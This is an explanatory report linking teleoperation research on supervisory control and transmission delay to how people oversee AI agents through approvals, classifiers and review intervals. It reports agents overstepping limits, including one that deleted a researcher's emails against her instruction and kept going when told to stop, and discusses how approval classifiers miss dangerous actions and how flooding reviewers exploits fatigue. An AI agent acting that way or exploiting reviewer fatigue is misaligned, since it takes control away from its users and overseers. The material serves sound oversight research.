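# Supervisory control from teleoperation, applied to overseeing AI agents

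## What supervisory control is and where delay enters it

In supervisory control, a person intermittently tells a machine what to achieve and monitors its progress. In between, the machine closes its own control loop, meaning that it acts, measures the result and uses the measurement to choose its next action. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the idea in 1967. Engineers at the time wanted to operate robot arms in space, and the signals to and from such arms arrive late. The name comes from an analogy with the workplace, where a supervisor gives general directives and staff turn them into detailed actions, then report back in summary.

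Many people now work with AI agents in much the same way. An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a task through a series of actions such as running commands, editing files or using websites. Its user sets the task, lets it work and checks on it from time to time. In both settings, the supervisor's response to a mistake takes effect some time later, when the machine's situation may have changed.

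### Direct control, supervisory control and full autonomy

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and actuators (motors, grippers and other moving parts) that a person controls from a distance. In *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues arrange the ways to control a teleoperator along a spectrum.

Direct control, in which the person commands every movement, is at one end of the range. In the 1940s and 1950s, Raymond Goertz built pairs of linked arms for handling radioactive material. The operator moved one arm on the safe side of a shielded wall, and gears and cables made the arm on the far side move and stop with it.

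Supervisory control lies at the other end of their spectrum. The operators of NASA's Mars rovers define the goal of a movement, and the rover reaches it using its own sensors. Robots that run a program without human input, such as a spot-welding robot on a car assembly line, fall outside the spectrum. The welding robot may be far simpler than the rover, but it is fully autonomous in the sense that matters here because nobody instructs it between cars.

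Real systems often mix these. Researchers have proposed surgical robots that sense the heart's motion and add it to the surgeon's commands, so the surgeon can operate as if the heart were still. Niemeyer and colleagues call such mixtures shared control. Sheridan later helped divide the range between manual work and full automation into ten levels.

Sheridan points out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the supervised machine need not be remote. An agent running on its user's laptop therefore qualifies, as does a rover on Mars. The machine need not be sophisticated either. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop held for the US National Research Council, gives an elevator as the simplest case. The doors close automatically, but an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in can press the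 "door open" button to reverse them.

### Open and closed loops

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines a closed loop as two systems connected so that each one's output feeds into the other. Cutting the connection in either direction opens the loop. The book's early engineering example is the centrifugal governor on a steam engine, a pair of weighted balls that the engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the balls fly outward and pull a linkage that closes the throttle. When it slows, the balls drop back and the throttle opens again. This keeps the engine's speed roughly steady even when its load changes. A throttle fixed in one position would be open-loop control, and the engine would race whenever the load came off.

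An open-loop movement, in the same sense, is a movement or series of actions made without feedback on its results. For example, a welding robot makes an open-loop movement if it follows a stored path and cannot detect that the car body is two centimetres out of place.

Supervisory control has a strict meaning and a loose one. In the strict meaning, Sheridan and Hennessy write, the computer closes a loop through its own sensors, its actuators and the surroundings, so it can respond to new information under a general authorization from the supervisor. In the loose meaning, the computer only expands a command into detailed actions and carries them out without immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell the two apart, because in both cases everything passes through the computer. The difference shows when something unexpected happens after the instruction is sent. An AI agent that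 runs a program's tests, reads the failure message and edits the code again is closing its own loop. An agent that issues twenty prepared commands without reading any of the results is operating open-loop, however capable its model is. This report uses the strict meaning from here on.

### The supervisor's five functions

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. To plan a rover's drive, for example, the supervisor works out what the rover can do, chooses the rock it should reach and sets limits, such as the steepest slope it may climb. The supervisor then teaches the rover by turning the plan into instructions its computer can execute, and monitors the drive to judge whether it is going as intended. The supervisor intervenes by interrupting the automatic operation, either to change the instructions or to take over the controls.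 Finally, the supervisor learns from the finished drive to plan the next one better.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops that connect the functions in its summary of the framework. The inner loop runs from intervening back to teaching. If the rover slips on a slope, the supervisor halts it and sends a new route. The outer loop runs through learning back to planning. Even if the drive ends well enough, a supervisor who has seen how badly the wheels grip in sand plans the next route around it. Sheridan and Hennessy add a third, much shorter loop within monitoring, where the supervisor makes small adjustments to an automatic controller's target values while it runs.

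Sheridan and Hennessy describe the loop between learning and planning as running at long intervals, the loop between intervening and teaching at intermediate intervals, and the adjustments within monitoring at very short ones. The same delay therefore disrupts the faster loops more. A ten-minute signal delay to Mars hardly matters to a supervisor planning a rover's drive for tomorrow, but it makes it impossible to steer the rover around a rock that its front wheel is about to hit.

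The list of functions is a convention, and Sheridan has varied it. In the short essay *Automation*, he lists six, treating the diagnosis of problems as a separate function. Who performs a function also varies from system to system. In a nuclear power plant, according to Sheridan and Hennessy, electronics trigger the emergency safeguards when conditions become extreme, while the human supervisor handles less threatening failures from start to finish.

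In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) group the five functions into three phases for AI agents. The user plans and teaches when configuring the agent and writing its task, monitors and intervenes while the agent acts, and learns when inspecting what it did. They see the difficulty in the middle phase, since a user who reviews every action gives up most of what delegation was meant to save. Park and colleagues rework the five functions into seven stages for coding agents.

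### Why a late correction can enlarge an error

Åström and Murray describe the benefits of feedback but also note that it can make a system oscillate or run away. Delay is a common cause, and a simple case shows why.

Suppose a robot arm swings from side to side of its target, with an error at time t of e(t) = A sin(2πt/T), where A is the size of the swing and T is the time for one full cycle. The operator pushes against the error in proportion to its size, but sees it D seconds late, so the push is –k·e(t – D), where k sets how hard the operator pushes. With no delay, the push always opposes the error and the swing dies down. If the delay is half a cycle, D = T/2, the push becomes +k·e(t), because a sine wave shifted by half a cycle is the same wave upside down. When the arm is to the right of the target, the operator sees it on the left and pushes it further right. Shorter delays do some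 of the same harm, and a push that arrives a quarter of a cycle late points the wrong way half the time.

An arm that starts at rest can build up such a swing. In the table below, the arm starts 8 centimetres to the right of its target, and once a second the operator moves it by some share of the error shown on the screen. The figures are the arm's true distance from the target in centimetres, negative to the left.

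| Seconds elapsed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live picture, full correction | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture 2 seconds old, full correction | 8 | 0 | –8 | –16 | –16 | –8 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Picture 2 seconds old, one-quarter correction | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | –0.5 | –1 | –1.1 | –1 |

In the second row, the operator's first correction is exactly right. But the screen still shows the arm 8 centimetres to the right, so the operator makes the same correction twice more. By the time the picture updates, the arm is 16 centimetres too far to the left, and the next round of corrections throws it off further still. The third row has the same delay but smaller corrections, and the error shrinks slowly, with a slight overshoot. Delay therefore makes a loop unstable only when the corrections are too strong for it.

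A real operator would soon see what was happening and change tactics, for instance by making one movement and then stopping until its result is visible, a strategy called move-and-wait. This doesn't work when the control handle pushes back. Some teleoperators feed the forces on the remote arm to the operator's hand, and a force that arrives late moves the hand, which sends an unwanted command to the arm. Sheridan reports that both theory and experiment rule out continuously feeding delayed force back to the controlling hand. The German space robot ROTEX, which flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, had a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds, and Niemeyer and colleagues note that force feedback was not feasible. ROKVISS, a German robot launched in 2004 and mounted on the outside of the International Space Station, had a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and its operators on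 the ground could feel what the arm touched.

Supervisory control deals with delay by moving the fast control loop to the remote site. Sheridan describes one computer beside the supervisor, which helps with planning, commands and displays, and another at the remote site, which runs the arm from its own sensors. The slow link connects the two computers, so it is outside the loop that has to react quickly. Sheridan adds that this arrangement helps even when the link is fast, because a machine on site can react to an impending collision or a slipping object sooner than a distant person can. But the supervisor's corrections still have to cross the link.

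### Loop delay for a robot and for an agent

Loop delay is the time from a machine's action until the supervisor's response to it takes effect. In that time, the result must reach the supervisor, the supervisor must notice it, understand it and decide what to do, and the new instruction must reach the machine and take effect.

For a robot in space, most of the delay comes from transmission and signal processing. A geosynchronous relay satellite hangs about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. Sending a picture to the operator through the satellite and a command back the same way covers roughly 144,000 kilometres, which takes light just under half a second. *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, a description of work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a range of half a second to two seconds, depending on the number of relays, and reports that operation starts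 to suffer at a few hundred milliseconds. Distance explains little of ROTEX's 6 to 7 seconds. A path through two such satellites and back accounts for only about one second, so the equipment that received, repackaged and forwarded the data must have added most of the rest. For a robot on Mars, distance again causes most of the delay, which is several minutes. Published delay figures usually leave out the operator's thinking time, which makes little difference for Mars but may be most of the total on a half-second link.

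For an AI agent the proportions are reversed. The agent's output usually reaches its user's screen in a fraction of a second and an instruction to stop goes back as fast, so almost all of the loop delay is the time a person needs to notice, read and decide. What that delay means depends on how quickly the agent works:

actions ahead = loop delay ÷ time per action

If an agent completes one action every 5 seconds and its supervisor needs 60 seconds to respond, the agent will be 60 ÷ 5 = 12 actions past the mistake when the instruction arrives. The supervisor might spend 20 seconds noticing that something looks wrong, 30 reading enough to be sure and 10 typing the instruction. Some of those 12 actions may build on the mistake. Others may already have repaired it, in which case an instruction to undo the change could remove the repair, much as the operator in the table corrects an error that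 is no longer there. The resemblance is loose, since an agent's mistakes do not swing around a target as an arm does, and no formula gives the delay at which supervision becomes unstable.

The same 60 seconds can also be harmless. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. At 36 items an hour, each item takes 100 seconds, so a supervisor who responds within 60 seconds can step in before the agent finishes the next one. This holds only while the supervisor is watching. If the research leader checks the log once an hour and the agent sends a badly judged reply just after one check, it will have handled about 36 more items by the next. Unlike the travel time of a radio signal, an agent's loop delay can therefore go from seconds to hours within an afternoon, depending on what else its supervisor is doing.

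These calculations assume that the agent keeps working while the person responds. An agent can instead stop for approval, which is a person's permission to carry out an action or a plan before the agent begins it. The agent then takes no further actions while it waits, so it is idle for those 60 seconds.

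## Working a remote arm through a delay

McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, credits Ferrell with discovering that remote manipulation is possible despite a delay. Before the first experiments, some engineers had surmised that it wasn't. Most operators soon stop correcting continuously and turn to move-and-wait, pausing after each movement until they can see its result. This keeps the control loop stable because they see the effect of each correction before making the next.

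### Grasping a block at MIT

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, asked people to grasp a small block with a simple remote arm that could move in two directions and close its jaws. The delays were 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. The operators could see the arm clearly but not the control they were moving. They could still do the task with a delay, but it took longer as the delay grew. In some circumstances, Sheridan and Ferrell could predict how much longer the task would take from measurements that did not depend on the delay.

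*Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) extended the work to simple and complex tasks, with a delay between the operator's control and the arm. Most operators adopted move-and-wait on their own. A modified version of the earlier method accurately predicted their completion times from data Ferrell collected without a delay.

In these experiments the arm responded late, whereas in others the picture arrived late. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, a Stanford study of remote driving, Adams (1961) argues that the operator's task is the same either way, because what matters is the total time between sending a command and seeing its result.

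### Predicting how long a task will take

The prediction works because move-and-wait leaves the movements themselves much as they were and inserts pauses between them. The reasoning comes down to a short sum:

t(I) = t₀(I) + N(I) × (t_r + t_d)

Here t(I) is the completion time for a task of difficulty I, and t₀(I) is the time the same task takes without delay. N(I) is the number of corrective movements, each of which has to wait for feedback. The delay is t_d, and t_r is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. If the task only counts as finished once the operator has seen the final result, the completion time increases by one more delay.

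The difficulty I is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the distance to be moved to the margin of error at the end. Moving the jaws 16 centimetres and stopping within 1 centimetre of the target has a difficulty of 4, because 16 is 2 to the fourth power. Stopping within half a centimetre raises the difficulty to 5, and within a quarter of a centimetre to 6. Ferrell found that the number of waits rises linearly with I. Each halving of the margin therefore adds the same number of waits, each lasting a full delay.

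The table below applies the sum to two invented tasks at the delays of the 1963 experiment. The easy grasp takes 4 seconds without delay and needs 3 corrections. The fine grasp takes 6 seconds without delay and needs 8 corrections. All times in the table are in seconds.

| Delay | 0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy grasp | 4 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| Fine grasp | 6 | 15.6 | 24.4 | 33.2 |

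For the easy grasp with a 3.2-second delay, the sum is 4 + 3 × (0.2 + 3.2) = 14.2 seconds. Without delay, the fine grasp takes one and a half times as long as the easy one. With the 3.2-second delay, it takes more than twice as long, because every correction adds the delay again and fine work needs more corrections.

*Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (Hoffmann and Drury, 2019) derives the straight-line relation for a robot moving along a straight path and reports empirical support for it in every case examined. The relation held whether the control set the robot's position or its speed, and whether the delay came before or after the control action.

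### A full-sized arm with a 3.5-second delay

Ferrell's arm was rudimentary, so his results might not carry over to an arm that can reach and turn in every direction. Black (1970) tested this in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised. He used a manipulator with six degrees of freedom, enough to put an object at any position and angle within reach. The manipulator copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. It could also pass contact forces back to the operator, but Black switched this off.

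Two video recorders produced the delay. The first recorded the camera's picture on a tape that ran to the second, which played it back. With the heads 26.25 inches apart and the tape moving at 7.5 inches a second, the picture on the monitor was 3.5 seconds old. Black surrounded the operator's booth with black drapes and played white noise through the headphones so that the operator couldn't see or hear the arm directly.

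Three students who had never used a remote manipulator practised for an hour and a half a day over three days. In the tests, they stacked one block on another, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over an upright peg. Each task had a large and a small version. The blocks were 38 or 13 millimetres wide, and the 12.7-millimetre pegs had to fit holes 25.4 or 15.9 millimetres across. Each student did every version ten times with a delay and ten times without, for a total of 360 trials.

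Black had not suggested any technique to the subjects, and they did not know of the earlier studies. All three adopted move-and-wait, as did everyone in the preliminary tests. At first they overshot in every direction, but the overshoot shrank with practice. They crossed open space in big, careless moves, then closed in with many small ones, waiting after each. They also moved in several directions at once, and Black thought it would have been hard to train them to line up one direction at a time.

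Tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. Black calls the round number a coincidence, since a different delay would have given a different ratio. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds, which is consistent with every correction adding a reaction time as well as a delay. When Black plotted average completion time against the average number of waits, for whole tasks and for parts of tasks, the points lay close to a straight line. Ferrell's result therefore holds for a conventional arm too, at least for three practised students and one length of delay.

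Black also timed three parts of each task: getting hold of the object, carrying it, and positioning it at the end. With the delay, positioning took up a larger share of the total time and carrying a smaller one. Carrying also took longer when the object had to go into a tight fit. In the peg task with delay, it averaged 1.9 seconds longer for the narrow hole than for the wide one, although the distance was the same. One extra 3.5-second wait in every other trial would account for that difference.

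The evidence on precision is less consistent than the overall pattern. For the plate, hole size made no clear difference to positioning time without delay, but with delay the small hole took significantly longer. For the peg, hole size had a very clear effect without delay and a weak one with it. Black suspected that the flat television picture was the reason. Without delay, subjects could judge depth by wobbling the peg quickly around the hole until it looked right. With delay they could not, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it, whatever the hole's size. The delay therefore added pauses and also made it harder to tell where things were, an effect that the calculation of completion time leaves out.

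### An arm controlled by speed

In the experiments of Ferrell and Black, the position of the operator's hand set the position of the arm. On many other machines, a switch or stick sets how fast the arm moves. Ferrell had predicted move-and-wait and a straight-line relation for these as well. Pennington (1983), in *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, tested the prediction at NASA's Langley Research Center. Four subjects aged 17 to 25 steered a simulated arm with five degrees of freedom. They inserted a probe into the five holes of a flat board in a set sequence, then returned to the first hole for a sixth insertion. The delays were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 seconds.

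Subjects controlled the arm in two ways. In joint-by-joint control, the subject set the speed of individual joints at the waist, shoulder, elbow and wrist. Turning any one joint both shifted and tilted the probe. In resolved-rate control, the subject commanded a movement of the probe itself, such as straight forward, and the computer calculated how fast each joint had to turn.

The subjects switched from continuous control to move-and-wait when the delay was a quarter of a second or longer. The table gives the average time for the six insertions and the average distance between the probe tip and the centre of the hole.

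| Delay (seconds) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-by-joint: time (seconds) | 468 | 570 | 632 | 869 | 1,260 |
| Joint-by-joint: tip error (cm) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Resolved-rate: time (seconds) | 142 | 196 | 192 | 257 | 440 |
| Resolved-rate: tip error (cm) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Pennington concluded that delay had no effect on accuracy. The tip error under joint-by-joint control did rise gradually with delay, but the angle of the probe did not get worse, and the subjects hit the board outside a hole about as often with a 2-second delay (8 times) as with none (9 times). Pennington had told them that accurate alignment mattered more than speed. They could take as long as they liked, so the delay slowed them down. An operator with a deadline might well have lost accuracy instead.

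The straight lines that best fit the average times, with Δt for the delay in seconds, are:

joint-by-joint: T = 460 + 399Δt

resolved-rate: T = 137 + 145Δt

In Ferrell's account, the number that multiplies the delay is the number of waits. That would mean about 399 waits for six insertions under joint-by-joint control (66 per insertion) and about 145 under resolved-rate control (24 per insertion). Pennington did not count waits, but in an earlier set of runs without delay he recorded how often the subjects operated the controls. With the same display, they averaged 273 inputs per run under joint-by-joint control and 109 under resolved-rate control, which is fewer than the estimated waits but of the same order. Some of the gap may come from the cameras, since a subject who switched to another view also had to wait for it to appear. The comparison is rough, and one of the four subjects was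 different, but it supports Ferrell's idea that how people perform a task without delay largely determines how much time a delay will add.

It also shows how much time a control that needs fewer movements can save. Resolved-rate control saved 326 seconds with no delay and 820 seconds with a 2-second delay.

An arrow in the corner of the screen made the waiting easier. It appeared as soon as a subject operated a control, while the rest of the picture was delayed. It confirmed that the computer had received the command and that a result would follow. The subjects found it most useful at the longer delays. When a wire behind one of the switches broke, the missing arrow made the fault quick to find.

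People do not always adopt move-and-wait. In *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020) had participants guide a robot arm by moving their own arm through the air. The robot normally began to follow after about 90 milliseconds, and the experimenters raised this to 250, 500 or 750 milliseconds. In other trials they made the robot slower instead. Participants learned to cope with a slow robot but developed no strategy for the longer latencies. Copying a person's hand cannot fully explain this, since Black's manipulator did that too and all of its operators waited. The tasks may matter more, because stirring a cake pan and tracing handwriting invite continuous motion, and participants had one minute for each. A delay of 3.5 seconds is also much harder to ignore than one of 0.75 seconds.

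### What move-and-wait costs and what it needs

Completion time grows with both the delay and the number of corrections. The fine grasp in the example above needs 8 corrections and takes 6 seconds without delay. With a ten-minute delay, it would take about 80 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting. McCandlish warns that a long delay combined with a complex task can make the completion time intolerable.

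Waiting is also tiring if the operator has to hold the arm in place. Black's subjects had trouble keeping their hands still for 3.5 seconds, even when they steadied the control with the other hand. Breathing alone moved the control enough to spoil an accurate alignment, and the drift got worse as they tired. By the time the picture arrived, the arm might have left the position it showed. Black recommended a brake at the operator's fingertips to lock the arm during each wait, and considered it more essential the longer the delay. An arm controlled by speed doesn't need a separate brake for this, because it stops when the operator lets go of the controls.

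The scene also has to stay still. Suppose the hole in Black's tighter peg task had drifted sideways at 1 millimetre a second. Because the picture was 3.5 seconds old, the hole would have been 3.5 millimetres from where the screen showed it, which is more than the 3.2 millimetre difference between the diameters of the hole and the peg. Waiting would not have helped, because the operator would still have been aiming at where the hole used to be.

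Adams studied tasks of this kind. Subjects steered a line on an oscilloscope along a winding "road", with lags from a quarter of a second to 6 seconds. Anyone who stopped to wait for the delayed line would have fallen behind the road. To do well, subjects had to work out where their vehicle was from the commands they had recently sent. Adams expected this to get harder as the vehicle went faster and the terrain became more complex.

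Even when nothing else in the scene moves, an operator working through a delay cannot correct a movement before seeing it. Black's subjects sometimes pressed the jaws down so hard that the arm stuck against the table and could only move upwards. They had no force feedback, so they could not feel this happen, and some needed several moves and waits to find the cause. Black ended and repeated any trial in which a mistake changed the task itself, so the completion times do not reflect such mistakes. An operator in orbit may have only one block, and so may not be able to start again after a mistake like this.

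Longer movements reduce the number of waits but let an error grow further before anyone sees it. Operators of remote arms balanced the two intuitively, making large moves through open space and small ones near the target. The supervisor of an AI agent faces a similar choice when setting the agent's step size, the number of actions it takes between reviews.

Other methods shorten the waiting itself. A predictive display shows the operator the expected result of a command before the delayed picture arrives. McCandlish tried handing some of the corrections to the machine. In a computer simulation, operators used two simulated fingers to pick up a block and place it in a hole, and could call on three automatic routines. One grasped and lifted the block, one searched for the hole, and one lowered and released the block. The routines used simulated touch sensors in the fingers, and the operator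 could switch the routines off at any time.

McCandlish found that this supervisory mode had some advantages when the task was difficult to control directly. The grasping routine could detect with its own sensors when the fingers had closed on the block. On a delayed link, its operator would wait once for the whole grasp instead of once for every correction.

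## How much an AI agent should do between approvals

An operator who works a remote arm by move-and-wait decides when to stop, and the arm stays still until the operator moves it again. By default, an AI agent starts a new action as soon as the last one finishes, so it runs to the end of its task unless somebody builds in stops.

Telling an agent to wait for approval is not enough, because it may not follow the instruction. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of the instruction files that people write for agents, distinguishes checkpoints that the harness enforces from checkpoints that are only written requests. The harness is the software that carries out the model's commands, and it can hold a command until a person approves it. A written request works only if the model follows it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent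 Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to check with her before it acted. The agent started deleting emails from her inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop.

### Where to put the stops

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to ask before every action that could change something. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this by default before it ran a command or edited a file. This is move-and-wait with a step size of one. But the operator of an arm waited to see the result of each move, while a user has to approve a command before it runs, when its effect can be hard to foresee. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. In one example, an agent asks to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine, but approving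 it also approves whatever code the script contains.

Users can instead approve a plan. The agent lists what it intends to do, the user accepts or changes the list, and the agent carries it out. For the supervisor, this is like commanding a single long movement in teleoperation, although the agent reads its own results along the way and can adjust. People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission requests. Some of those plan rejections may mean only that the user wanted a different design. Plans also leave out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong argument in a low-level command, such as the wrong folder in an otherwise sensible deletion.

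A third arrangement lets the agent do routine work freely but stops it before risky actions, much as Black's subjects slowed down near the target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of caution in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites. Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

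It is hard to decide in advance what counts as risky. Claude Code's users can write rules that let certain commands run without approval, and by June 2026 almost half of the active command-line users had written one. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program to run. Anthropic points out that this is practically the same as allowing every command.

### Leaving approval to a classifier

The fourth arrangement gives the decision to another model. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans in August 2026.

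Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read, search and edit files inside the project immediately. The user can undo those edits through version control. A classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If that judgment is to block, the classifier reasons about the action before making a final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action.

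When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to stop and ask the user. The classifier's closest counterpart in teleoperation is a computer at the remote site that stops the arm before a collision. The user no longer sets the pace of the work, and most sessions can run without waiting for them.

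The second look makes the classifier less disruptive but also less strict. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, the quick judgment alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second look raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

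Anthropic also compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions and users may choose different modes for different work.

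Careless testers alone can't explain a gap as large as 13.6% to 89%. But the classifier only checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. An agent can spend an afternoon writing harmless code that solves the wrong problem, and the classifier will allow all of it. Someone still has to review the work, and how often they should do so remains an open question.

### A rough formula for the step size

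The following illustrative calculation uses invented numbers and is not a published result. Suppose a person reviews the agent's work after every *k* actions, and the agent waits *w* seconds for each review. Each action takes *a* seconds and goes wrong with a small probability *p*. If any of the *k* actions went wrong, the agent returns to the last approved state and repeats all *k*.

Shared among k actions, the review costs w/k seconds per action. The chance that a step contains a mistake is about p·k, and redoing the step takes k·a seconds. The expected cost of redoing is therefore p·k·k·a per step, or p·k·a per action. Adding the two gives the extra time that each action costs:

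cost per action = w/k + p·k·a

Longer steps make the first term smaller and the second term larger. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

k = √(w/(p·a))

With a two-minute review (w = 120), ten-second actions (a = 10) and one mistake in every 1,000 actions (p = 0.001), the best step size is √12,000, or about 110 actions. The agent would work for about 18 minutes between reviews. The table shows the extra seconds per action for several step sizes.

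| Actions per step | 1 | 10 | 50 | 110 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | 120 | 12 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Redoing | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 120 | 12.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Halving or doubling the step from the optimal 110 actions raises the overhead by only a quarter, so a supervisor with only a rough estimate of p can still choose a reasonable step size.

The best step grows slowly as agents improve because of the square root. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes should take steps of about 346 actions, only 3.2 times as long. The best step also becomes 3.2 times as long if a minute of the supervisor's time is worth ten minutes of the agent's, because w is then in effect ten times larger.

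### Actions that the agent cannot redo

The formula assumes that the agent can always return to the last approved state. It usually can for code under version control, but it cannot take back a payment or an email, or restore a deleted database that had no backup. Actions like these need approval beforehand, wherever they fall in the step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that an agent that asks only afterwards is notifying the person, who no longer has any control over the outcome.

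Such a check is worth making if, on average, it saves more time than it takes. Suppose checking a command takes 10 seconds, and one command of that kind in 1,000 is a mistake. If the check always catches the mistake, it saves time overall when the damage would take more than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, to repair. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, that threshold rises to about 20 hours. By either threshold, a command that deletes a company's customer records is clearly worth checking, but one that overwrites a scratch file is not.

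Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that checkpoints should come before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and that constant approval leads to superficial consent. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent had done, but only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints were. The systems may have controls that the documents leave out, but most of the documents don't make clear whether a person gets to decide before or after any damage is done.

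### Longer steps are harder to review

The formula also assumes that every review takes the same time and catches every mistake. In practice, longer steps take longer to read. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds to get back into the task and then 1 second to read each action. The reading time per action is the same whatever the step size, so only the 20 seconds affects the choice, and the best step falls to √(20/0.01), or about 45 actions.

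Missed mistakes matter more, because the last approved state may then be wrong too. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser and lists its actions as it goes. The participants found the lists long and repetitive. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordered pizza and side dishes and believed the log's record that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart held only two.

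Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an improved display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These studies are small, but they suggest that a supervisor can't safely let an agent do more between approvals just because it writes a good summary.

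### Approval fatigue

Asking for approval more often may not catch the mistakes that reviews of long steps miss, because people who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the decline among the testers is hard to explain without it.

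Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 problem reports involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. An attacker could also exploit fatigue by flooding the reviewer with approval requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that a system can become less safe if it refers too many actions to a person. It recommends limiting referrals to prevent such flooding.

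With the numbers above, an eight-hour working day contains about 24 reviews, one after every 110 actions. That is fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst, although a two-minute review is more tiring than a single prompt. Approving every ten-second action would mean well over a thousand prompts a day.

Reviewers of larger pieces of work may tire as well. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality that could test this. The approval rate for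 human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Fewer prompts do not guarantee better answers either. Yan asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group reviewed every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. The third group set four rules in advance, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

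| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
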